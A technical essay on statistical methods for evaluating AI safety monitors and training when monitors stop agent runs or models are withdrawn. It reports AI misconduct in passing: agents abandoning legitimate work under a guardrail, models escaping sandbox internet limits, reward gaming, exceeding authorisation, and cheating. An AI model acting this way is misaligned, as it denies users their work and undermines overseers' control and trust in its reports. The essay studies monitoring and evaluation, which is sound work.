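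The SACE's group contains only runs that would finish in both arms, but a run belongs to the group for CSE(1) if it finishes when the monitor can stop it. In an experiment where the monitor can always stop runs and only the warnings vary, the evaluator can see which runs belong to the CSE(1) group. Comparing finished runs is also fair in that experiment, because the warnings don't change which runs finish.

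CSE(1) equals the SACE under two further assumptions. One is monotonicity, here that the monitor never helps a run to finish. The other is that the power to stop runs affects the score only by ending runs. Together with A_Y partial isolation, this gives what Stensrud and colleagues call full isolation. The steps are

SACE = E[ Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | S(1) = 1, S(0) = 1 ]

= E[ Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | S(1) = 1 ], by monotonicity

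= E[ Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | S(1) = 1 ], by full isolation

and the last line is CSE(1). In a drug trial where treatment only helps people survive, the matching effect is the one with the survival component switched off. The rule in both cases is to use the setting under which fewer finish.

The two effects differ if full isolation fails. Suppose the agent's instructions mention that a monitor may stop it, and the resulting caution lowers the success rate of always-survivors from 70% to 67% even without warnings. Warnings lower it further, to 62%. The SACE is minus 8 points because it includes both drops. CSE(1) is minus 5 points because it includes only the drop from warnings, since the agent is equally cautious with and without them. If the monitor also helps some runs to finish, CSE(1) includes those runs and the SACE excludes them.

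### An experiment with four arms

In medicine, the modified drug often doesn't exist, but an engineer can often build the equivalent for a monitor by adding two settings to its configuration file. The evaluator then randomly assigns 1,000 runs to each of four arms. The results below use the same invented runs as before and assume that the 200 runs the monitor would stop succeed 25% of the time with warnings alone.

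| Arm | Finished | Succeeded | Success among finished runs | Success among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 | 480 | 60% | 48% |
| Warnings only | 800 | 440 | 55% | 44% |
| Stops only | 600 | 420 | 70% | 42% |
| Both | 600 | 390 | 65% | 39% |

The conditional separable effect with stops on is 65 − 70 = −5 points, which is the SACE. The evaluator gets it by subtracting one success rate from another, without weights, trimming or an assumed value for the ratio r. Its standard error is about 2.7 points.

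The last column is more useful to an engineer. It shows that switching off only the stops in the full monitor recovers 5 points, while switching off only the warnings recovers 3, so the engineer should look first at the threshold for stopping a run. The evaluator should also count harmful actions in each arm, because a setting that loses few points is no use if it doesn't prevent harmful actions.

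This experiment may need many runs. The gap between the two single-switch arms, 44% against 42%, shows which job has the larger effect, but its standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take nearly 10,000 runs per arm. Copying runs when the monitor first acts, as in the previous section, could reduce that number.

The warnings-only arm removes only the monitor's stops, which can be done. Some runs will still time out or crash, as they would in use, so the arm also differs from a hypothetical experiment in which every run finishes. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) calls the universal elimination of competing events a "generally impossible scenario".

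The monitor with switches has to behave like the original. If the original stops an agent that ignores three warnings, a silent version has no warnings to count, so the engineer might have it count the commands that would have triggered one. If the checks take time, all four arms should include the same delay, or the delay should have its own switch, which makes eight arms. When the engineer has to rebuild the monitor to add the switches, the evaluator can run a six-arm trial, as Stensrud and colleagues suggest. The two extra arms run the agent with the original monitor and with no monitor, and their results should match those of the "both" and "neither" arms.

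### What two arms can recover

Without the extra arms, the evaluator has to estimate how monitored runs would have gone if the monitor had stopped runs silently. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) explains that a four-arm trial with no dropout identifies separable effects by design, while a two-arm trial needs untestable assumptions. Among other things, Stensrud and colleagues' version requires researchers to record the common causes of survival and the outcome, including those that appear during treatment.

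If the evaluator has recorded only whether each task is short or long, the method gives the same +0.8 points as weighting by principal scores and is wrong for the same reason. Running the stops-only arm replaces the weighted success rate of 64.2% with the true rate of 70%.

Stensrud and colleagues reanalysed the prostate cancer trial that Wang and colleagues had used to estimate a SACE. The trial had only two arms, one given docetaxel and estramustine and the other given mitoxantrone and prednisone. They assumed that docetaxel and mitoxantrone affected survival, while the other two drugs affected only quality of life. They then estimated results for docetaxel with prednisone, a combination that neither arm had received. Among patients who would survive a year on docetaxel, quality of life fell by an estimated 6.1 points with prednisone, compared with 4.4 with estramustine. The 95% interval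 for the difference was −5.1 to 8.1, so the trial doesn't show which combination is better for quality of life.

*Robust Evaluation of Treatment Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Truncation by Death* (Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026) objects that a regulator usually wants to evaluate a drug in its current form, not a hypothetical reformulation. The same objection applies when an evaluator tests another company's monitor and that monitor has no separate switches. The objection is weak for a company that builds its own monitor and can release whichever version does best.

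### When a warning leads the agent to give up

The split fails if warnings change which runs finish. Suppose the monitor keeps 200 of every 1,000 runs from finishing, but stops only 120 of them directly. In the other 80, the agent reads a warning, gives up and submits nothing. The arms with both functions and with neither are unchanged, but the two arms with only one function are different.

| Arm | Finished | Succeeded | Success among finished runs | Success among all runs |
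|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 | 480 | 60% | 48% |
| Warnings only | 720 | 420 | 58.3% | 42% |
| Stops only | 680 | 440 | 64.7% | 44% |
| Both | 600 | 390 | 65% | 39% |

Switching off the warnings now recovers 5 points and switching off the stops recovers only 3, so the engineer should rewrite the warnings first. An ordinary two-arm experiment would give the same result for both versions of the monitor, and the SACE is minus 5 for both. The SACE therefore measures how much the warnings harm the runs that still finish, but not how many runs they cause the agent to abandon.

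With stops on, adding warnings lowers the number of finished runs from 680 to 600, a drop of almost four standard errors. This makes a comparison of the finished runs in those two arms misleading. It would suggest that warnings do no harm, since 65% of finished runs succeed with warnings and 64.7% without. The evaluator can instead trim the stops-only arm. If neither warnings nor stops ever help a run to finish, and stops affect the score only by ending runs, then 600 of the 680 finished runs in that arm are always-survivors. The SACE is minus 8.3 points if the other 80 are all failures and plus 5 points if they are all successes. These bounds are narrower than the minus 15 and plus 18.3 points obtained from the original two arms alone.

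Equal finishing rates wouldn't prove that the condition holds, because the warnings may rescue as many runs as they cause the agent to abandon. For an AI agent, the condition probably never holds exactly, since any warning changes what the agent writes next. The violation matters little if the runs that drop out resemble the ones that replace them, but much more if the warnings make agents abandon hard tasks in particular.

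*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) provides evidence that warnings alone can make an agent abandon work. Its guardrail learns rules from recorded failures and adds them to a coding agent's instructions. The guardrail can't block a command or end a run, so the experiment corresponds to the "neither" and "warnings only" arms. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 100 tasks three times in each arm. Every task combined legitimate work with one step meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a file that didn't exist.

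The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. These runs handled the bad step correctly, completed all the feasible legitimate work and did nothing abnormal. But the agent unnecessarily refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the 300 guarded runs, and in none of the unguarded ones. The share of runs that completed all the legitimate work fell from 49.0% to 42.0%, although the interval for that change, minus 17 to plus 3 points, includes zero.

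Three reviewers also judged what the guardrail had done in each guarded run.

| Judged effect of the guardrail | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no change in safety | 25 |
| Less safe, no legitimate work lost | 6 |
| Less safe, and legitimate work lost | 1 |

Legitimate work was therefore lost in 55 runs. In 29 of them, the guardrail had also prevented something abnormal, so the agent seems to have dealt with the danger and then failed to continue the task. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a rule applies. This may be hard to fix, because each rule already includes a safe alternative to the action it forbids.

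The reviewers' judgements are less certain than the counts, because each one depends on what the same run would have done without the guardrail, and because the reviewers could tell which runs had it. Their safety judgements closely match the experiment's results, with a net gain of 122 runs (129 gains and 7 losses) against a fall of 127 in the number of abnormal runs. Their judgements of legitimate work match less well. They found 55 losses, but the number of runs that completed all their legitimate work fell by only 21. Some of those 55 runs might have left work unfinished anyway. The guardrail may also have helped other runs complete their legitimate work, a gain the reviewers had no category for.

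Dai and Wang sort their rules into five groups, and the reviewers found the most harmful effects in the groups for writing reports and for finding files. Turning each group on and off separately would test whether the rules in those two groups cause the losses.

### Runs with partial scores over time

Some runs have scores before they end. For example, an evaluator might save the agent's code every ten minutes and record the percentage of tests it passes. A stopped run then has a partial record, and the evaluator could average each run's progress up to its own end. ICH's "while on treatment" strategy uses data in a similar way.

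But the average then covers different periods in the two arms. Most agents pass more tests as they work, so a monitor that stops a run at 20 minutes removes the later, higher scores from the average. The monitor would seem to slow progress even if it had no effect on any score before the stop.

Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, propose comparing the arms only over the period that a patient would survive with either treatment. They call this a "while guaranteed-survival" estimand. If T(1) and T(0) are the last checkpoints a run would reach with and without the monitor, it is

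E[ Σ w_t × (Y_t(1) − Y_t(0)) ], summed up to the smaller of T(1) and T(0)

where Y_t is the score at checkpoint t and w_t is the weight the evaluator gives to that checkpoint. Here are two invented runs for which we know the scores in both arms:

| Run | Arm | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without the monitor | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| A | With the monitor | 20% | 40% | stopped |
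| B | Without the monitor | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| B | With the monitor | 30% | 50% | 70% |

If we average up to each run's own end, run A gets 50% without the monitor and 30% with it, a loss of 20 points. Run B goes from 60% to 50%, a loss of 10, so the average loss is 15 points. Over the guaranteed period, run A counts only up to 20 minutes, and its averages are 35% without the monitor and 30% with it. Its loss is now 5 points and run B's is still 10, so the average loss is 7.5 points, and the other half of the original 15 came from comparing different periods.

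Changing the weights changes which effect is measured. If the evaluator uses only the last checkpoint reached in both arms, the loss is 10 points for run A and 20 for run B, or 15 on average. Zhao and colleagues caution that, for patients, this compares one treatment just before death, when the patient may already be deteriorating, with the other at a less critical time. A monitored run may likewise be going badly just before the monitor stops it.

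The guaranteed period leaves out the 80% that run A would have reached at 30 minutes without the monitor. Zhao and colleagues summarise such periods separately with a "while extended-survival" estimand, which adds scores that exist only with the treatment and subtracts scores that exist only without it. In this example, the estimand is minus 80 for run A and 0 for run B, or minus 40 on average. It describes work that took place in only one arm, not an effect on that work's quality.

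These two summaries cover every run, whereas the SACE at 30 minutes would use only run B. But they still require both T(1) and T(0) for the same run. Zhao and colleagues estimate them using assumptions that include monotonicity and a substitution variable like the misleading error log described earlier. Zhao and colleagues also assume that, given the recorded history, the outcome doesn't directly affect later survival. This assumption is doubtful if the monitor is more likely to stop an agent whose code is getting worse.

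An easier option for an evaluator with four arms is to estimate what Zhao and colleagues call a marginal separable effect. The evaluator keeps the stops on in two arms, turns warnings on in only one of them, and averages each run's progress up to its end. If warnings don't affect when runs end, both arms cover the same periods, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how long a run would have lasted without stops.

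In the prostate cancer trial, the estimates varied considerably with the choice of summary. The docetaxel group did 0.91 points better when compared on each patient's last score before death or the end of the study. The guaranteed-survival estimate was 4.28 points, and the marginal separable effect was 0.68. All three intervals include zero, so the estimates could differ by chance as well as because they measure different effects.

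Baklicharov and colleagues compare one treated and one untreated patient at the last time before either dies or has another intercurrent event, so they don't need to know how long each patient would survive both with and without treatment. An evaluator could do this with pairs of runs on the same task. Random assignment is enough to estimate the result, but the two patients may still differ because different kinds of people survive in each arm. This bias was small in Baklicharov and colleagues' simulations.

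The method's error isn't small for the invented monitor if each run has only a final score. Both runs finish in 48% of random pairs, and in those pairs the monitored runs succeed 5 points more often. The other pairs are compared at their starting score of zero, so they tie. The method therefore estimates a gain of 2.4 points (48% of 5), although the monitor lowers the success rate of always-survivors by 5 points. More checkpoints might help, but the monitor would still remove struggling runs from only one arm.

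### How the always-survivors change with the cut-off

SACEs at different cut-offs aren't directly comparable, because the always-survivors can differ from one cut-off to the next. In the prostate cancer trial, Zhao and colleagues' estimates favoured one treatment at three months and the other at six months and a year, though the intervals at all three times include zero. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading this reversal as a change in the treatment's effect, since the group of always-survivors shrank over the same period.

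Suppose that at every cut-off, the monitor lowers the percentage of tests passed by 2 points on short tasks and 11 points on long ones. In the next table, a run counts as lasting if it has already finished or is still going. We also assume monotonicity, so every run that lasts with the monitor is an always-survivor.

| Cut-off | Short tasks lasting with the monitor | Long tasks lasting with the monitor | Long tasks among always-survivors | SACE, in percentage points |
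|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 480 of 500 | 420 of 500 | 46.7% | −6.2 |
| 30 minutes | 440 of 500 | 310 of 500 | 41.3% | −5.7 |
| End | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 33.3% | −5.0 |

The monitor's effect on each kind of task stays the same as the runs go on. It seems to do less harm over time because long tasks drop out, which changes the average effect.

*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* recommends reporting, at each cut-off, how the always-survivors differ from everyone who started. For a single feature, the paper uses the standardised mean difference, which is the average among everyone minus the average among always-survivors, divided by the standard deviation among everyone. For the share of long tasks, this difference is 0.07 at 10 minutes, 0.17 at 30 minutes and 0.33 at the end. The Kullback–Leibler divergence combines all the recorded features into one number that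 is zero when the two groups have the same mix of features. It is harder to interpret and, unlike the standardised difference, needs an accurate model of who survives even when the trial is randomised.

These measures require less than the SACE. They need monotonicity and the survival rates in the arm where fewer runs survive, but no assumption about how always-survivors would score. The calculated mix of always-survivors is still right if the monitor rescues some runs that would have ended without it, provided that rescued runs make up the same share of surviving monitored runs for every kind of task.

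An evaluator could also keep the group fixed. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier work that takes the patients who would survive to a chosen time with either treatment, then follows the effect on them at every earlier visit. The same could be done with runs that would last 30 minutes in both arms. If the measured effect differed between 10 and 30 minutes, the effect itself would have changed, though only for those runs.

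Ortholand, Lee and Bind (2026), in *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death*, suggest pairing the SACE with restricted mean survival time, the average time patients survive up to a fixed limit. Reporting both shows the effects on function and survival, and researchers don't have to decide whether death is worse than severe disability. An evaluator could likewise report the monitor's effect on always-survivors next to its effect on how long runs last, without deciding whether a stopped run is worse than a failed one. A run that finishes early should count as lasting to the limit, because otherwise a faster agent would seem to survive for less time.

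## When a whole model is retired before testing ends

An evaluator can usually replace a crashed run with another run of the same model, but if the provider withdraws the model, the evaluator loses every remaining run. This is a particular problem for safety measures that work through training, because the two arms contain different models and a withdrawal can remove a model from only one arm. An evaluator testing a monitor can instead switch it on and off around a single model, so a withdrawal ends both arms at once.

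The unit of comparison is now the model, not the run. S is 1 if the evaluator scores the model before it is retired and 0 otherwise, and Y is the model's average score over all its runs.

### Reasons for withdrawal

Providers retire many models on a published schedule. In *Deprecations*, its public list of retirements, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4, o1 and several other models on 23 October, to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it currently has to retire old models because keeping them available is costly and complex.

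An evaluator can treat a scheduled retirement as unrelated to the safety measure's effect if the provider would have chosen the same date whether or not the model had the measure. If a developer adds the measure only to its newer models, the schedule will remove arm 0 first, so the evaluator should compare models of similar age. Retirements due to low usage are harder to handle, because safety training that makes a model refuse too much could drive its users away. OpenAI gave declining usage as a reason for some earlier retirements. It also allows itself to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, so the evaluator should find out why a model was retired early.

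Developers also withdraw models after poor safety results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

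An evaluator can't assume that this kind of withdrawal is unrelated to the effect being measured. If a developer gives several models a new kind of safety training and drops the one on which it fails, the remaining models make the training look more reliable than it is. Task performance, however, can look worse than it is. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. Dropping such a model from a study might remove a good task score along with a bad safety score.

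Sometimes a company only pauses testing or access. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026 because, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had found transcripts in which Claude may have accessed the internet from test environments. Its internal evaluations and those by outside partners had resumed with new protections by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

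Mint reports that in late September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (November 2026) says that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

A pause does a study little harm if it affects both arms equally and ends before the study does. But OpenAI's pause covered only its most capable models, and Anthropic's followed incidents with models running without their usual cyber safeguards. If a company paused only the tests of unsafeguarded models, a study of those safeguards would lose arm 0 but keep arm 1.

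The test may also have changed by the time it resumes. Anthropic now uses a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to end a task when a model tries to escape its test environment. It also now asks outside evaluators to use monitors that end a run when the model goes out of scope. If an evaluator scored arm 1 before such a change and arm 0 after it, the scores would come from two different tests, so repeating both arms is safer.

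### When the weights still exist

A retired model's score is usually missing rather than undefined, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned during training) still exist. Anyone who has them and the right software can run the test later. The evaluator can therefore use worst-case bounds without restricting the question to always-survivors.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says this preserves its ability to make old models available again. It doesn't promise to give outside evaluators access to these models, and the commitment might not cover a model that the company shelves before much internal use.

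Evaluators have more control when the weights are public. Google Cloud announced on 21 July 2026 that it would stop hosting 16 open models on 21 October, and listed a way for customers to deploy each one themselves. An evaluator could finish the study that way. The serving software might differ, so it would be wise to run the same tasks on both versions before hosting ends.

A retired model can also still exist but be unavailable to almost everyone. After agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted an internal research model involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. If a test of this model was unfinished, an outside evaluator would in practice have no way to obtain the missing score.

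In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. If a developer in this position deleted the discarded checkpoints, their scores would be permanently missing, because the checkpoints could have been tested before deletion but no longer can be. In a study of finished models, however, the score for that branch of training would be undefined, because the branch never produced a finished model.

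A score is also undefined if the question is about deployment and the model was never deployed. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so it has no rate of user complaints in its first month of public use. Testing its weights in a laboratory would answer a different question. The evaluator could count a shelved model as a failure, or estimate the safety measure's effect only among models that the developer would release whether or not the measure was used. The second option is a survivor average causal effect (SACE) with models in place of runs.

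### Twelve models and three withdrawals

In another invented study, a developer has 12 models and randomly chooses six for extra safety training. The outcome is the percentage of tasks that a model completes without exceeding its instructions, measured over 2,000 runs. The developer withdraws two of the models with extra training and one of the others before the evaluator can test them.

| Arm | Scores of the remaining models | Average | Models withdrawn |
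|---|---|---|---|
| With safety training | 68, 70, 73, 77 | 72% | 2 |
| Without safety training | 60, 64, 66, 68, 72 | 66% | 1 |

Among the nine remaining models, safety training seems to raise the score by 6 percentage points. To find the lowest possible effect, the evaluator scores both withdrawn models in the trained arm as 0 and the one in the other arm as 100. With six models in each arm, the averages are then 48% for the trained arm and 71.7% for the other, so the effect is minus 23.7 points. Reversing those scores gives averages of 81.3% and 55%, an effect of plus 26.3 points. The range is 50 points wide because each of the three withdrawn models adds one sixth of the 100-point scale.

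Suppose one trained model, which would have scored 72%, and the untrained model, which would have scored 66%, were retired on schedule. The developer withdrew the other trained model because the safety training had failed on it, and it would have scored 30%. The full averages are then 65% with safety training and 66% without it, so the true effect among these 12 models is a loss of 1 point. The measured effect was a gain of 6 points because the withdrawn model was never scored.

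If the weights of the two models that retired on schedule were preserved, the evaluator could still test them. Only one score would then be missing, and the bounds would narrow to minus 6 and plus 10.7. The reason for the failed model's withdrawal can narrow them further. If the evaluator concludes from the developer's own tests that it would have scored no higher than 68%, the score of the weakest remaining trained model, the upper bound falls to plus 5.3.

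More runs on the remaining models wouldn't narrow these bounds, and would do little to reduce the uncertainty from chance differences between models. The correct unit of analysis is the model, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the 6-point difference and a 95% interval of roughly minus 0.6 to plus 12.6. Treating all 18,000 runs (2,000 for each of the nine models) as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too small. The model-level interval still assumes that the withdrawals were unrelated to the scores.

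The reason is that runs of the same model resemble one another. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation,

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance between models and σ² is the variance between runs of the same model. Here ρ is only about 0.008, but with m runs per model the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. With 2,000 runs, this factor is about 17, so they are worth about 120 independent ones. Increasing the number to 200,000 runs per model would reduce the standard error only from 2.8 to 2.7 points.

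Scoring all 12 models wouldn't settle the question either. The estimate would be minus 1 point, with a standard error of about 7 points because a single failure strongly affects an average of six models. To learn how often the safety training fails, the developer would have to try it on more models.

### Methods from cluster-randomised trials

An evaluator studying safety training could use the estimator that Tong and colleagues developed for trials of whole clinics, treating each model as a clinic and its runs as the patients. The estimator combines two statistical models. The first predicts each patient's principal stratum from features recorded at the start. The second predicts the outcome within each stratum and includes a term that raises or lowers the scores of everyone at the same clinic. A computer alternates thousands of times between guessing the strata and updating both models,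 which produces a range of plausible SACEs.

The method needs monotonicity, starting features that help predict who survives, and enough clinics. In the main simulations, Tong and colleagues used 1,500 patients in 30 to 100 clinics, and the average estimate was within about 5% of the true SACE. Further simulations gave similar results with as few as 20 clinics of 25 patients each, but they caution against using the method in smaller trials. Twelve models are too few by that standard, however many runs each has.

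They applied their method to a trial of home sensors for elderly people, with 1,189 participants from 204 general practices. About 11% had died or become too ill to report their quality of life. The estimated SACE was −0.70 on a 100-point scale, with an interval of −3.11 to 0.83. Even with so many practices, they had to leave clustering out of the part of the statistical model that predicts the strata, because some practices were so small that the calculation didn't converge.

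The method also defines survival for each patient rather than each clinic, so it could help with a study in which some runs of each model end early, given enough models. If a whole model is retired before testing, the evaluator has no runs from which to estimate how it differs from the others. The evaluator would have to assume that it resembled the remaining models, which is doubtful if it was retired for poor safety results.

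An evaluator could instead apply the trimming method to models. Suppose that safety training can cause a withdrawal but never prevents one. Four of the six models with the training remain, as do five of the six without it, so the evaluator trims one of those five. Removing the lowest score gives an effect of plus 4.5 points, and removing the highest gives plus 7.5. These bounds apply only to models that the developer would keep with or without the training. They leave out the model on which the training failed, and the amount of trimming depends on a single model. The wider worst-case bounds better reflect the uncertainty in deciding whether to adopt the training.

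### Scoring the successor instead

An evaluator who uses a successor's score in place of a retired model's missing one needs evidence that the two models would score about the same. A new release can differ from the old one in its training, refusals and default settings, even if the two have nearly the same name, and these differences can change its scores on safety tests.

Providers recommend replacements for customers who need working software, without claiming that the old and new models behave alike. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol to replace GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and the original GPT-5. An evaluator who lost all six and followed this advice would include the same model six times. The substitution could also introduce the frequent cheating that METR found in Sol.

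The replacement may not last long either.

| Retired model | Shutdown date | Recommended replacement | Replacement's own shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 28 July 2025 | o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| o1-mini | 27 October 2025 | o4-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | gpt-5.1-chat-latest | 23 July 2026 |

Substituting a successor's score for a retired model's is most misleading after a safety failure. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 to establish stronger safeguards. If a developer releases a successor only once it meets the safety standard that the earlier model missed, the successor's score is little evidence of how badly the earlier model did.

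In the 12-model study, suppose the developer repairs the failed model and its successor scores 75%. Using that score in place of 30% raises the trained arm's average by 7.5 points and changes the estimated effect from minus 1 to plus 6.5. The evaluator's table would have no missing rows, but the answer would be worse than the one the bounds gave. Replacing an untrained model causes a different error if the developer has since adopted the safety training for all its new models, because the successor has then received the treatment and doesn't belong in the untrained arm.

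A successor can still be useful if the evaluator tests it alongside the old model before the old one is retired. If they score similarly on the same tasks in both arms, the successor can reasonably replace the old model in the remaining runs. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the successor's score separately, as a result for a new model.

### Planning for withdrawals

The best protection is to get some results from every model early. In the 12-model study, a first pass of 200 runs per model would take 2,400 runs and measure each score with a standard error of about 3 points, easily enough to distinguish a model at 30% from one at 72%. An evaluator who completes all 2,000 runs on one model before starting the next may never test the model that fails.

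Where possible, the developer should make two versions of each starting model, one with the safety training and one without, and the evaluator should test them side by side. Each pair then gives its own comparison, so differences between the starting models cancel out. If one version is retired, the evaluator still has the results both versions produced up to that day.

The evaluator should also put the tasks in random order, using the same order for both versions. If a model is withdrawn after 500 of its 2,000 runs, those runs are a random sample of all the tasks, and the standard error of its score is about 2 points instead of 1. If the evaluator had started with the easy tasks, the partial score would be too high. The partial score is usable only if results from before the withdrawal still count, so the evaluator should include that rule in the plan in advance.

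To keep access to a model for the whole study, an evaluator can avoid preview models, download open weights at the start, or ask the provider for a written commitment. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Studies that fine-tune a hosted model, meaning they train it further, need extra care because OpenAI disables fine-tuned versions when it retires the underlying model. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will also be unable to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, so an evaluator could not rebuild a lost version on that service.

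If a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, the agreement could let the evaluator finish the tests in an isolated environment run by the developer. If even that is too dangerous, the developer could share the results that led to the withdrawal, which may at least narrow the bounds.

The evaluator should register every model and its study arm before testing starts, and keep the entry if the model is withdrawn. The entry should give the date and stated reason for the withdrawal, how many runs the model had completed, and whether anyone still holds the weights. It should also record whether the people who made the decision had seen any of the study's scores, since a developer who sees scores as they come in could withdraw a model before a bad score becomes public.
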